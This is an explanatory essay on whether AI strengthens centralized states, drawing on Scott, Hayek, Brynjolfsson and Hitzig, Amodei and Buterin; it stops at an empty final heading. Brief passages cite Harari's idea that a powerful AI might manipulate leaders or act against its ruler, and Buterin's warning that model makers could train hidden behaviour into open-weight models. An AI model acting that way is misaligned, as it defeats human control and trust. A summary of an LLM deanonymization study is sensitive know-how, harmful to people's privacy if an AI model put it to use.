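# Does advanced AI shift power toward the centralized state?

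## What a state must know and do to control a population

A national government rules millions of people its officials will never meet. To tax, conscript, vaccinate or arrest them, officials need to know who they are, where they live and what they own, and they need people to carry out their decisions. For most of history, governments struggled to meet these two needs, so they had less power in practice than in law. Artificial intelligence (AI) affects how governments can meet both, but scholars disagree about whether it will shift power toward the centre, meaning the top of a national government and the agencies it directly commands, or toward those who can act without the centre's permission: citizens, local governments, associations, journalists, firms and opposition groups.

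Central control has four steps. First, officials collect information about the population. A secret police force like East Germany's Stasi needed a great many people just to do the watching. Second, officials sort, compare and summarize the information until it can support a decision. Third, they act on the decision through agents such as tax collectors, police officers and clerks. Fourth, they secure compliance by force, by penalties or by making life difficult for anyone who stays outside the system. Trouble at one step can undermine the others. For example, an excellent list of taxpayers is of little use if nobody will collect the tax.

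### Legibility

*Seeing Like a State* (1998), by the Yale political scientist James C. Scott, is the best-known account of how governments learned to take the first two steps. Scott set out to explain why states always seem to be at odds with people who move around, such as nomads, hill farmers and runaway slaves, and came to think that much of the trouble was that officials could not see them. He called the premodern state "partially blind" because it had no detailed map of its land or its people and no common measure for comparing districts. Scott's word for what it lacked is legibility, meaning how far a society has a form that officials can read, count and act on.

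Legibility depends on who is looking. Scott's *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010) describes a road in Connecticut between the towns of Durham and Guilford. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, which tells each of them where it goes. But an ambulance dispatcher can't tell which road "the Durham Road" is, because several nearby towns have one. State maps avoid this ambiguity by labeling the road Route 77.

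Surnames have a similar history. Until at least the fourteenth century, most Europeans had no permanent family name. Tax collectors needed surnames to tell people apart, though neighbours did not, especially in a country like England, where nine men in ten might share just six Christian names. When a man offered no second name, the clerk made one up. In 1427 the government of Florence tried to list its subjects and record their wealth, homes, land and ages. In the surviving records, a third of households in the city declared a second name, compared with a fifth in the smaller towns and a tenth in the countryside, which shows how far the government's administration reached. The project failed because of popular resistance, uncooperative local elites and its cost.

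A colonial version of the same exercise included all four steps. In 1849 the Spanish governor of the Philippines, Narciso Clavería, decreed that Filipinos should take permanent Spanish surnames from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages of the catalogue, so whole towns ended up with surnames beginning with the same letter. Local officials were to fill in an eight-column register of tribute, labour duties, age, occupation and other details, from which Manila could compile statistics. Teachers had to stop pupils from using any other name, and priests and officials had to refuse any document that lacked the new one.

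Much went wrong with Clavería's surname reform. Some local officials sent in incomplete returns, or none. Clerks rarely recorded people's old names, so the government could no longer trace property and tax payments back past the reform. A census in 1872 was a fiasco. Yet by the twentieth century the great majority of Filipinos used the names Clavería had chosen for them, because they dealt more and more with a state that accepted no others.

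Land surveys let the state identify property, as surnames let it identify people. A cadastral map shows every landholding to scale and links each numbered plot to the owner who owes tax on it. Scott contrasts this with an imaginary village, pieced together from real Southeast Asian practices, where everyone understands the rules for using land but no map of plots and owners can show them. Families hold cropland only for the main growing season and redistribute it every seven years according to family size. After the harvest, anyone may graze animals on it. If a storm fells a tree, the trunk goes to the family that planted it, the branches to the immediate neighbours, and the leaves and twigs to whichever poorer villager carries them off.

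Governments usually resolved the mismatch by imposing individual freehold on villages, which a distant official could record and tax. Rights that did not fit the record tended to disappear. Under the "permanent settlement" in British India, the people who paid the land tax became full owners, while millions of cultivators, tenants and labourers lost their customary access to the land.

A state needs simplified records to rule, and Scott takes their benefits seriously. Universal vaccination and well-aimed poor relief are impossible without them, though the same lists can also guide a deportation. But simplification also destroys local knowledge, much of it tacit, meaning that people use it but cannot easily write it down or pass it on. Scott's evidence that this knowledge matters is the work-to-rule strike, in which workers nearly halt a factory by following its written rules to the letter.

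The worst damage came when planners treated the simplified picture as a blueprint. Scott uses the term "high modernism" for the belief that society can be redesigned from above on scientific lines, and he illustrates it with German forestry. In the late eighteenth century, German foresters began by counting timber, then planted forests that were easy to count, with a single species, all of one age, in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century, until the soil was depleted. In human affairs, Scott argues, a full-scale disaster needs four things together: a legible society, a high-modernist ideology, an authoritarian state willing to use force, and a civil society too weak to resist. Legibility supplies only the capacity, and AI adds to that capacity but may leave the other three conditions unchanged.

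The political theorist Jacob T. Levy points out in Cato Unbound (2010) that Scott's planners often learn what they need by reshaping society until they can read it. He contrasts them with the planners described by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who stressed how dispersed knowledge is and whose planners fail because they lack information.

### Reading without forms

An AI model is a computer program that has learned patterns from large amounts of data, stores them as numerical parameters, and uses them to classify, predict or generate content. Large language models do this with text; other models transcribe speech or recognize faces and objects in images. Scott's list of the traditional features of official facts helps show what these models change. Such facts cover only what officials care about. They are written down, static, aggregated across people, and standardized so that cases can be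 compared.

Large organizations have had to standardize what they record about people. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) explains why, using the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's contrast between "thin" and "thick" description. A thin description is a number or a ticked box, while a thick one is a verbal account that keeps the context. Only people could produce or interpret thick descriptions, and no institution could hire enough of them, so large organizations used thin ones. Language models remove much of that limit. For instance, a researcher looking for signs of distress in social media posts used to write a scoring guide and train assistants to apply it by hand. A model can apply the guide to any number of posts, and Kommers and colleagues propose having it write the guide as well. They are arguing about what is possible, not reporting measurements, and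 they hope for better hospitals and schools. But they also see that a state with enough personal data could use these methods to police thought without Orwell's legions of informers.

The other items on Scott's list also apply less strictly. *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (Farrell and Fourcade, 2023) compares bureaucratic categories with those of machine learning, which throws away less information, sorts people more finely and revises its categories as new data arrive. Netflix places viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities". Some lenders have used the average battery level of a person's phone to help judge whether they will repay. Only the first item still applies more or less unchanged, since somebody still decides what to look for.

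The way a state gathers information affects how easily people can resist it. When officials needed people to fill in forms, people could stall, as the Florentines did. When people could see what officials were counting, they could change it. After France began taxing doors and windows, for example, peasants built houses with fewer of them. Farrell and Fourcade argue that categories hidden inside an algorithm are much harder to contest, because people often do not know which category they are in. Resistance is still possible, though. The Belfer Center's *Seeing Like a Data Structure* mentions Amazon drivers who hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's system.

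AI can also join scattered records into a file on one person. Investigators could already do this with structured data, since a postal code, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87 percent of Americans. Unstructured text was much harder to use until recently. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages. They removed the names, handles and links, then gave an AI agent with web search a summary of what each user had written. The agent correctly named 226 of them, got 25 wrong, and mostly declined to guess at the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

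These accounts were easy to identify, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, because people who link to their own CV are not trying to stay anonymous. In a second set of tests, a language model extracted identifying details from each account, searched a pool of candidates for similar ones, reasoned about the closest matches and rated its own confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99 percent of its guesses were right, the method matched 45.1 percent of Hacker News accounts to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for an older technique. It managed only 2.8 percent when linking the same person's accounts across film discussion groups on Reddit, because people reveal much less about their identity when they write about movies than when they write about their work.

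The models relied on clues that a skilled investigator would also have spotted, so the only change is that such work now costs less. A government that already holds phone, tax and travel records would start with richer material than the open web offers and would presumably do better, although Lermen and colleagues did not test that.

Data about people can still misrepresent them. Rinehart (2024), in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, cites a 2019 Pew Research Center survey in which 27 percent of Facebook users said the company's advertising categories misrepresented them, and another 11 percent had no category at all. Those categories predate today's language models, so the figures are a poor guide to what is possible now. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a more durable reason for caution in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They treat AI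 models and bureaucracies as ways of compressing a complicated world, and any compression loses information. A model trained to do well on average does so partly at the expense of rare cases and small groups, and its output may not show when it is unreliable. An official could check a cadastral map by visiting the field, but often has no comparable way to check a risk score.

### Three meanings of "centralized"

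Arguments about AI and centralization often conflate three contests for power: between the state and society, between national and local governments, and between rulers and their own officials.

The older tools of legibility tended to strengthen the central state against its subjects, local elites and its own local officials all at once, so these three effects are easy to confuse. A national land survey, for example, exposed peasants' holdings. It also threatened the taxing powers and exemptions of the local nobility and clergy, who blocked the survey that Louis XIV's minister Colbert proposed for France in 1679. And it made it harder for local officials to keep their district's taxes down by understating its acreage.

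AI can increase one of these three kinds of power without increasing the others. A city police force that buys face recognition gains power over the city's residents but may not give the central government any more power. A ruler who replaces civil servants with obedient software gains power over the bureaucracy, even if citizens remain as hard to govern as before. A weak central government also doesn't necessarily leave people freer. The economist Brad DeLong, in Cato Unbound (2010), recalls the tenants of Flavius Apion, a landowner in the late Roman Empire who also headed the emperor Justinian's bureaucracy. Justinian knew little about what happened in the countryside where they lived, which left them exposed to beatings by Apion's private soldiers.

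Farrell and Shalizi distinguish rulers' control of officials from the state's control of citizens, and treat both as open questions. They note that if senior officials start judging their juniors by AI-written reports, the juniors can have their staff write documents that make the reports flattering. This discussion is mainly about the state's gain in power over society. It covers rulers' control of officials where that determines whether the state can act on what it knows, and mostly leaves out the balance between national and local government.

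Large firms also simplify the world, and Scott thought they did it as ruthlessly as governments when it was profitable. But many more people can use AI than could have carried out a national land survey, which few outside government could do. Some AI models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machines.

Some expect AI to strengthen the central state by removing the limits on reading, reasoning and staffing that kept it from managing a whole country. Others expect AI to spread power away from the state, since citizens, firms and opposition groups can use similar tools. Still others think AI will leave rulers misinformed, because frightened people hide what they think and the models learn only from what people are willing to reveal.

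## The view that AI strengthens the central state

The historian Yuval Noah Harari (2018), in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, describes democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. A democracy spreads information and decisions among many people and institutions, while a dictatorship gathers both in one place. In the twentieth century, centralization was a handicap because nobody at the centre could process all the information fast enough to decide well. Harari counts this among the reasons the Soviet economy lagged so far behind the American one. AI could remove the handicap and perhaps make centralization an advantage, because machine learning works better with more data. A government that pools everything it can learn about a billion people should get better algorithms than one that respects privacy and has partial records on a million. For example, a government that ordered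 everyone to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical data would gain a large lead in genetics over any country that kept such data private.

Harari also argues that rulers will need their subjects less. The workers who carried out the revolutions in Russia, China and Cuba were vital to the economy, and they used that to gain political power. People whom AI has made economically useless would have no such leverage, and the same technology would make them easier to watch. He cites the West Bank, where Israeli monitoring of calls, posts and travel lets surprisingly few soldiers control some 2.5 million Palestinians. In 2017, however, Israeli security forces arrested a labourer there because Facebook's translation software had mistranslated his "good morning" as "hurt them".

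The computer scientist Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and the AI group at the Chinese company Baidu, made the economic case in Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage*, also from October 2018. Ng said that large amounts of data and fast computers "allow information to flow very quickly to the center". Central planning had crippled the Soviet economy and China's before 1979, but Ng thought it could now begin to challenge the free market. The neuroscientist Nicholas Wright disagreed in the same article. Wright said that democracies and autocracies have both used radical new technologies before, and that a vast system of control costs a lot to run. Wright allowed that it might become cheap enough to compete with liberal democracy, "but that's still just a bet".

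Harari and Ng claim that AI will make centrally run countries more productive and that it will make their rulers harder to resist. Either claim could be true without the other, since a government can run its economy badly and still police its people well. Anyone defending the productivity claim has to answer the best-known argument against central planning, which Hayek made in 1945.

### Hayek's problem and Lange's computer

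In the 1920s and 1930s, economists argued about whether a socialist government could run an economy as well as markets do. Ludwig von Mises said it could not, because without private ownership, factories and machines would have no market prices, so planners could not tell which uses of them were worthwhile. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

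Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, objected to the phrase "with enough information" because nobody ever knows what everybody wants and what resources there are. These facts exist only as scattered and often contradictory bits in the heads of millions of people. If one person did know them all, finding the best use of the resources would be a problem of pure logic.

Hayek conceded that a panel of experts might be the best place to keep scientific knowledge, but his argument was about "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". Examples include knowing that a machine is idle, that a warehouse has surplus stock, or that a tramp steamer has an empty hold, which a shipper can make a living by filling. Such facts matter, he argued, because economic problems arise only when something changes. An economy's totals look stable only because people constantly adjust,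 as when one supplier steps in at once after another fails to deliver.

Hayek argued that a central authority would have to receive local knowledge as statistics, which lump together things that differ in location, quality and other details. A decision may depend on those details, so he concluded that it has to be left to the "man on the spot". That person also needs to know something about the rest of the economy, which he learns from prices. If a source of tin fails somewhere in the world, for example, the price of tin rises and tens of thousands of users economize on it, though hardly any of them know why.

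Some of this knowledge is tacit, like the know-how that Scott's work-to-rule strikers withheld. Much of it can easily be written down, such as the fact that a ship is half empty, but that fact is known in one port and will be out of date within days. The difference matters for AI because a planner with good sensors and a fast network might keep track of half-empty ships without capturing anyone's tacit skill.

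Two decades later Lange answered the critics again in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He had originally proposed that planners set prices by trial and error. They would start with arbitrary prices, then raise a price whenever demand exceeded supply and lower it whenever supply exceeded demand, until the two matched. This was meant to meet an objection he attributed to Hayek and Lionel Robbins, that nobody could solve the thousands of simultaneous equations that describe an economy in balance. Lange wrote that with electronic computers his answer would be "so what's the trouble?", since a machine could solve the equations in under a second. He saw the market as a kind of computer too, but a poor one, because it was slow and prone to booms and slumps, and it made some people richer and others poorer in the process of reaching a solution.

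Lange was more careful than that line suggests. He accepted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that shops already distributed consumer goods well enough. He also thought computed forecasts would still need confirmation from actual markets. He saw the computer's best use in long-term investment, where today's prices are a bad guide because investment changes what people earn and want. For example, people didn't want television sets until there was a television industry.

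Even so, Lange had answered only part of the objection. A computer can solve equations once somebody has filled in the numbers, but Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody can fill them in, because they depend on local knowledge, such as which ships are sailing half-empty. To revive Lange's case, AI would have to gather and interpret that knowledge as well as calculate with it.

### When central ownership pays

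Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that advanced AI will shift power toward the centralized state, and work out the conditions under which it would favour central control. They focus on "transformative" AI, meaning AI that can do all the cognitive work humans do. Erik Brynjolfsson is an economist at Stanford, and Zoë Hitzig is at Harvard's Society of Fellows.

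Their model is about firms, such as a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. Each café is an asset that either its manager or headquarters can own. Everyone can put effort into the business, for instance by learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can specify that effort in advance. How hard people try therefore depends on what they expect to get when they divide the proceeds. A manager who owns her café can threaten to run it without headquarters, so she gains more from learning local tastes than a manager who would leave with nothing.

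The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula in game theory. Each party's share is the average of what it adds when it joins the business, taken over every order in which the three parties could join one at a time. Managers can work alone or with headquarters, but they can work with each other only if headquarters takes part.

The result then depends on two numbers. The coordination gain, λ (lambda), is how many times as much a manager's extra effort produces when headquarters directs both cafés together rather than hers alone. It is at least 1. Local autonomy, α (alpha), is the fraction of that effort's value that the manager could get without headquarters. It ranges from 0 to 1.

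Write V for what a little extra effort by a manager adds when all three parties work together, and v for what it adds when she works with headquarters and only her own café. Her reward for the effort is then:

- if headquarters owns both cafés: V/3 + λv/6
- if each manager owns her own café: V/3 + v/6 + αv/2

The fractions are the chances of each situation across the possible orders of joining. A manager arrives before headquarters half the time, for example, which is why her fallback of working alone has a weight of one half. Central ownership strengthens the middle term by the factor λ but takes the fallback away. It also always gives headquarters a stronger reason to invest. So central ownership is sure to produce more in total if it motivates the managers better too, which happens when λ/6 is greater than 1/6 + α/2. Multiplying by six gives the first condition:

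λ > 1 + 3α

If managers can achieve nothing alone (α = 0), any gain from coordination is enough. If they can get a fifth of the value alone (α = 0.2), coordination has to multiply the value of their effort by more than 1.6, and if they can get all of it (α = 1), by more than 4.

To add Hayek's problem to the model, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give each manager a second asset, her local knowledge, and assume that her café is worthless without it. Suppose first that she cannot transfer this knowledge. Even if headquarters owns both cafés, when it works with only one manager, the other café is useless because the person who knows how to run it is missing. The coordination gain therefore disappears from the middle term. Headquarters has the same incentives whoever owns the cafés, but the managers have weaker incentives if they don't own them, so local ownership always produces more, as Hayek concluded.

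If AI makes the knowledge transferable, headquarters can own both the café and the knowledge, and the condition λ > 1 + 3α applies again. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe three ways for this to happen. Software can digitize existing records, learn tacit skills from transcripts and other traces of people at work, and find patterns, such as signs of fraud, that no human could have listed. A shopkeeper used to know better than any executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but executives at Walmart's headquarters in Arkansas can now see this in the sales data.

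They also note that the same logic can favor decentralization. If knowledge once held at headquarters becomes easy to copy, local managers can use it, and decentralization may work where it did not before. They still expect centralization to prevail where the gains from coordination are large.

The last ingredient is attention. Let there be N managers, and let headquarters be able to process only K of their cafés when it makes its decisions. The coordination gain applies only to those K. If the managers are all alike, central ownership is sure to produce more when

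λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With two managers and enough capacity for both, this reduces to the earlier condition. In general, the threshold rises when managers can do well alone and falls when headquarters can process more.

In a chain of 100 cafés whose managers could each get a fifth of the value alone, N = 100 and α = 0.2. The threshold is about 2.41 if headquarters can process 50 cafés and about 1.20 if it can process all 100. A coordination gain of 1.5 is below the threshold at 50 cafés but exceeds it from 81 onward. Only headquarters' capacity to process information changes in this example, and Harari and Ng think AI increases that capacity in governments.

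The numbers depend heavily on the assumption that a café owned by headquarters adds nothing in the middle term if headquarters can't process it, not even the ordinary value v it would have under local ownership. This heavily penalizes central ownership when headquarters is overstretched. If such cafés kept their ordinary value, the threshold at half capacity would be about 1.41 instead of 2.41, and a gain of 1.5 would be enough even at that capacity. AI would still have an effect in the same direction, but it would make less difference.

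Both conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Central ownership produces more when λ is above the threshold, but it may also produce more when λ is below it, for instance because headquarters' effort matters much more than the managers'. So the model can show that AI makes centralization safe to recommend in more cases, but a gain that falls short of the threshold does not prove that local ownership is better.

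### The evidence from firms, and the forces against

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of centralization in American retailing. In the 1980s the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked every store to its Bentonville headquarters by satellite from 1987, and central staff decided what each store would stock. The four largest retailers' share of sales rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Firms that invest more in information technology also tend to grow larger.

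This is decent evidence that computers can shift decisions away from shop managers. It is weaker evidence about AI, since most of it predates today's models and market concentration has other causes, including the waves of private-equity takeovers that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also describe. Their one example of a language model running a business by itself is Anthropic's Project Vend, a small shop where the model made some absurd choices and failed to turn a profit. They acknowledge that past trends may not predict what more powerful AI will do.

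They also discuss several forces that work against centralization. Some knowledge may be hard to transfer, such as the social cues a person picks up in a room, or how to handle rare situations with little data. Even an economy run entirely by AI would leave some decisions to machines on the spot. A trading program or a combat drone may have milliseconds to react, and a rover on Mars can't wait for instructions from Earth. No one can write down in advance what an AI agent should do in every situation, so it may need some discretion, as human managers do.

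Other obstacles are a matter of choice. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can stop anyone from pooling data, and licensing rules can require a human pilot or physician. People may also prefer that a human judge pass sentence. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect the technical obstacles to affect a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves, and conclude that transformative AI implies "significantly more centralization of decision-making". They expect the shift to be uneven, because local decision-making has an advantage in turbulent or inventive times, when someone has to react quickly to new local information.

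### From firms to states

The model is much less convincing for a country than for a café chain. The parties in the model agree on who owns what, and they choose the arrangement that produces the most in total. Rulers and subjects make no such agreement. A ruler who takes half of a small harvest can end up with more than one who takes a tenth of a large harvest. A ruler may therefore centralize even when the coordination gain is too small to justify central control and the country becomes poorer as a result.

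The model also treats local autonomy, α, as a fact about technology, but in politics a state can lower it. Clavería's surname decree did this in the Philippines. In the model's terms, it made central control more attractive by making the alternative worse. A government could use AI in the same way. But AI could also raise α by giving towns, firms and associations expertise that they used to get from the capital.

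In Project Syndicate in June 2023, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu raised a more basic objection to AI planning. He argued that even if an AI could do all the calculating and data collection that markets do, which he called "a very big if", the concentration of power would be dangerous in itself. His example was the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. Stalin had enough information and used it to extract as much grain as possible, so the famine was not the result of a miscalculation.

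The famine is a good reason not to want AI planning, as Acemoglu argues, but it also supports the view that AI strengthens the central state. To seize grain, officials need to know roughly where it is, but not its best use, which is the kind of knowledge Hayek thought no planner could have. Coercion requires much less knowledge than good planning does, so AI could be very useful to the police even if it failed as a planner. For the same reason, Hayek's argument never offered people much protection from a government willing to make them poorer.

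Acemoglu's other objection is that Hayek was concerned with how an economy adapts to change, and so with how people create information as well as how they use it. Acemoglu suggests that even an all-powerful language model could not handle knowledge that by its nature cannot enter into statistics. This seems overstated as a claim about what AI can read, since Walmart's sales data already contain much of what Hayek's shopkeeper knew, but it is more convincing about knowledge that does not exist yet. Sales records show what people bought from the goods on offer, but no database records what they would have done with a product nobody has tried to make. A planner could run experiments, but would have to let many people try things without approval, which is already a form of decentralization. The model also assumes that knowledge reaches headquarters undistorted, which is doubtful when the people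 supplying it are afraid of headquarters.

Finally, centralization within firms may not strengthen the state. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how large firms could turn economic power into political power by lobbying and by controlling the AI systems people use to search for and summarize the news. Acemoglu worries about the same thing, and notes that Google and Microsoft were leading the technology's development. In both accounts companies gain the power, and the central government shares in it only if it can command them.

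### Amodei's four tools

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, presents a version of this view that hardly depends on economics. He assumes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what a government could do with it. He worries most about four possible tools of autocracy.

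AI surveillance would increase legibility more than any other tool. Amodei thinks that powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, read all the world's electronic communications and make sense of them. A government could then list everyone who disagrees with it, including people who have never said so, and break up opposition before it grows. Amodei's most persuasive example is more modest. He writes that it would probably be constitutional for the American government to record every conversation people have in public. Until now there was little point, because nobody could have sorted through the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and piece together the loyalties of most citizens. People could then lose their privacy without any change in the law, because it had depended on how much work it took to listen to them.

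Fully autonomous weapons would let a government act on what it knows. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. A ruler with such weapons would also no longer depend on soldiers, who might refuse an order. Propaganda would reduce the need for force. Amodei points to people who have fallen in love with chatbots or developed delusions while talking to them, and infers that a much more capable AI that had learned about people over years could essentially brainwash many of them into any ideology. The last tool is a "virtual Bismarck", an AI strategic adviser that could help a ruler use the other three tools and invent more.

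The evidence for these four is uneven. China already uses AI in its surveillance of the Uyghurs, and drones already do much of the fighting in Ukraine, though Amodei notes that they are not yet fully autonomous. In a later essay from 2026, Amodei cites Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview as proof that AI can now threaten banks, infrastructure and national security through cyberattacks, which makes his claim about breaking into computers easier to believe. The claim about brainwashing has the least evidence. Some users become attached to a chatbot, but this does not show that a government could choose what most of a country will believe, and Amodei offers no measurements to connect the two.

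Amodei also has interests in this debate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The essay recommends that the United States refuse to sell chips to China and that AI companies supply democratic governments' armed forces, and both would suit Anthropic. But Amodei's list of those who might abuse the four tools extends beyond Anthropic's rivals. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, then democracies that are strong in AI, then undemocratic countries that host large datacentres, and then AI companies, which have the technology but lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He ranks democracies second because the tools would need so few operators that a leader might get around the safeguards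 that normally keep armies and spies from turning on the public. He would therefore rule out mass domestic surveillance and propaganda, and allow autonomous weapons only with close oversight.

All four tools strengthen a ruler only if the AI does what the ruler wants. In 2018 Harari assumed it would, writing that AI "will probably always obey its human masters". He had changed his mind by *Nexus* (2024). Deccan Herald's review of the book, *Will AI shape our political future*, says he now sees AI as both useful and dangerous to totalitarian regimes, since it would make total surveillance easier but a system with that much power might sometimes act against the autocrat. In a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari argues that dictatorships are more exposed to this danger than democracies. An AI that had learned to manipulate an American president would still have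 to deal with Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies, whereas a dictator has spent years getting rid of such obstacles. On this account, AI could still concentrate power at the centre, but the ruler might not be the one who holds it.

Amodei considers the objection that nuclear weapons would deter conquest by an AI-equipped army. He is not sure they would, since powerful AI might find ways to locate submarines or blind the satellites that detect launches, and there might never be a clear moment to retaliate against a takeover by surveillance and propaganda. Even if deterrence worked against other states, it would not protect people whose own government has turned on them.

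The other objection is that people will find countermeasures, such as drones to fight drones, better cyberdefence and ways to make people resistant to propaganda. Amodei replies that these will work only for those with comparably powerful AI. He worries that whoever leads in AI will be hard to catch, because each generation of AI helps to build the next. Even if several great powers stayed level, each could still repress its own people, since "the populations don't have powerful AI to defend themselves".

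Much of Amodei's case rests on that last assumption. Citizens can already download capable open-weight models, but he is thinking of a government that runs millions of copies of the best model in a datacentre, and a model on a laptop would be little defence against that. Whether this imbalance is decisive depends on the task. The defender in a drone war may well need to match the attacker to win. But a capable AI may be enough to encrypt a message, check an official lie or help a small group do the work of a large one, even if the government has a better AI.

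## The view that AI spreads power outward

In *You and the Atom Bomb*, published two months after Hiroshima, George Orwell (1945) thought the difficulty of making an atomic bomb mattered a great deal for how much power states would have over people. He proposed that, with some exceptions, an age tends toward despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple.

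Orwell credits the success of the American and French revolutions to the musket, which was effective enough to win battles and simple enough to make almost anywhere. The rifle that came next was more complicated, but scores of countries could make it and it was easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons, such as tanks and bombers, gave states the advantage, and by 1939 only five countries could wage large-scale war. Orwell thought an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralized police state, but might also have brought back barbarism.

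AI fits both halves of the rule, because training the most capable models takes money and industry on the scale of building a battleship, while copying a trained model costs almost nothing. Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives to the largest companies' AI for the Decentralization Research Center's *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026). They found that chip manufacturing and the largest training runs remain concentrated, but that everything else has working alternatives, which don't need to match the best models to be useful.

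A country with muskets could make more of them, but someone who downloads an open-weight model usually can't train the next one, so the supply of new models depends on a few companies that choose to keep publishing. Orwell also wrote that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it", and governments will have AI too, usually better AI. Whether cheap models spread power therefore largely depends on what people can do with them that a government can't easily undo.

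### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has one of the most developed proposals for using technology to spread power, but he does not expect AI to do so by itself. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) starts from the Chinese proverb that the sky is high and the emperor is far away. Rulers of large empires had limited attention and had to rely on local agents, so their opponents could always find somewhere to regroup. Buterin fears that AI will remove these limits. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with about 500 employees, and he worries that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 people, or even a board of five, control a whole country.

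Buterin's response is a programme he calls d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He wants to speed up technologies that make it easier to defend than to attack, and to choose ones that don't depend on a central authority to run the defence. Easy defence lets people govern themselves without relying on a protector who may end up ruling them for good. His examples are Switzerland and Zomia, both protected by mountains. Zomia is the Southeast Asian highlands where, in Scott's account, people lived for centuries beyond the reach of lowland states.

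Buterin wants engineers to build technology that, like mountains, makes people harder to control from the center. One example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A woman with a digital passport could prove that she is a citizen without revealing which citizen she is. Officials have usually had to identify people to decide what they are entitled to, and many registers began for this reason. Zero-knowledge proofs would let officials check a right without adding anything to a file. Another example is Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that attaches a correction to a post when people from across the political spectrum approve the correction, so that no central office has to rule on what is true.

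The mountains are a less comforting precedent than Buterin suggests. Scott ended his history of Zomia at around 1950 because roads, telephones and helicopters had by then extended the state's reach into the hills. Switzerland's mountains protected it from foreign armies but did not stop the Swiss government from collecting taxes. The zero-knowledge passport is similarly limited, because it works only if the government agrees to accept it, and a government that wants a file on everyone has no reason to agree. Encryption and privately run AI models are more useful against such a government because people can use them without its cooperation, although it may punish them if it finds out.

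AI safety researchers also objected that d/acc would take too long. If superintelligent AI is only a few years away, there won't be time to build all these defences, and somebody has to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, called this the most compelling argument against his essay. He suggested making people legally liable for harm they do with AI and, as a stronger measure, an emergency brake. Industrial AI chips would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep working. The same signatures would work for every chip, so nobody could halt a rival's computers and keep their own running. The brake would be meant to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two while leaving consumer laptops alone. Because all three signatures are required, each body would hold a veto over most of the world's AI. Buterin favours decentralization,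 so his proposing this much central power shows how hard it is to spread out control of a technology that might be catastrophic in anyone's hands.

Buterin has since tested how much a person can do without relying on an AI company. This matters because a question typed into an online chatbot goes to a company's servers, where a government may be able to demand it, while a model on someone's own computer can answer without sending the question anywhere. In *My self-sovereign / local / private / secure LLM setup, April 2026*, he describes running Qwen3.5, an open-weight Chinese model, on a high-end laptop. He found laptop models already good at transcription, summaries, translation and checking grammar. His model wrote a working game of Snake on the first attempt, but it failed at a difficult piece of cryptographic programming that Anthropic's Claude then solved at once. It also put the walk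 from Paris to Rome and back at 312.5 kilometres, when the true figure is 2,768. He also warns that a model's maker could have trained hidden behaviour into it, which the user would be unlikely to spot.

The debate has since moved to whether a few companies should be allowed to pull ahead. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, argues against the blogger Scott Alexander's "plan C", in which the more responsible AI companies race to build dangerous AI first so that they have time to make it safe. Buterin thinks this amounts to the same thing as an openly nationalist race, since both rely on trusting the "good guys" with a lead. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* summarises his alternative as a combination of public access to models, distributed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Writers on civil liberties have reached similar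 conclusions. After Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published a manifesto on AI, Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) endorsed the goal of open, decentralised AI but called him the last person to trust with delivering it.

### Chatbots and the censor

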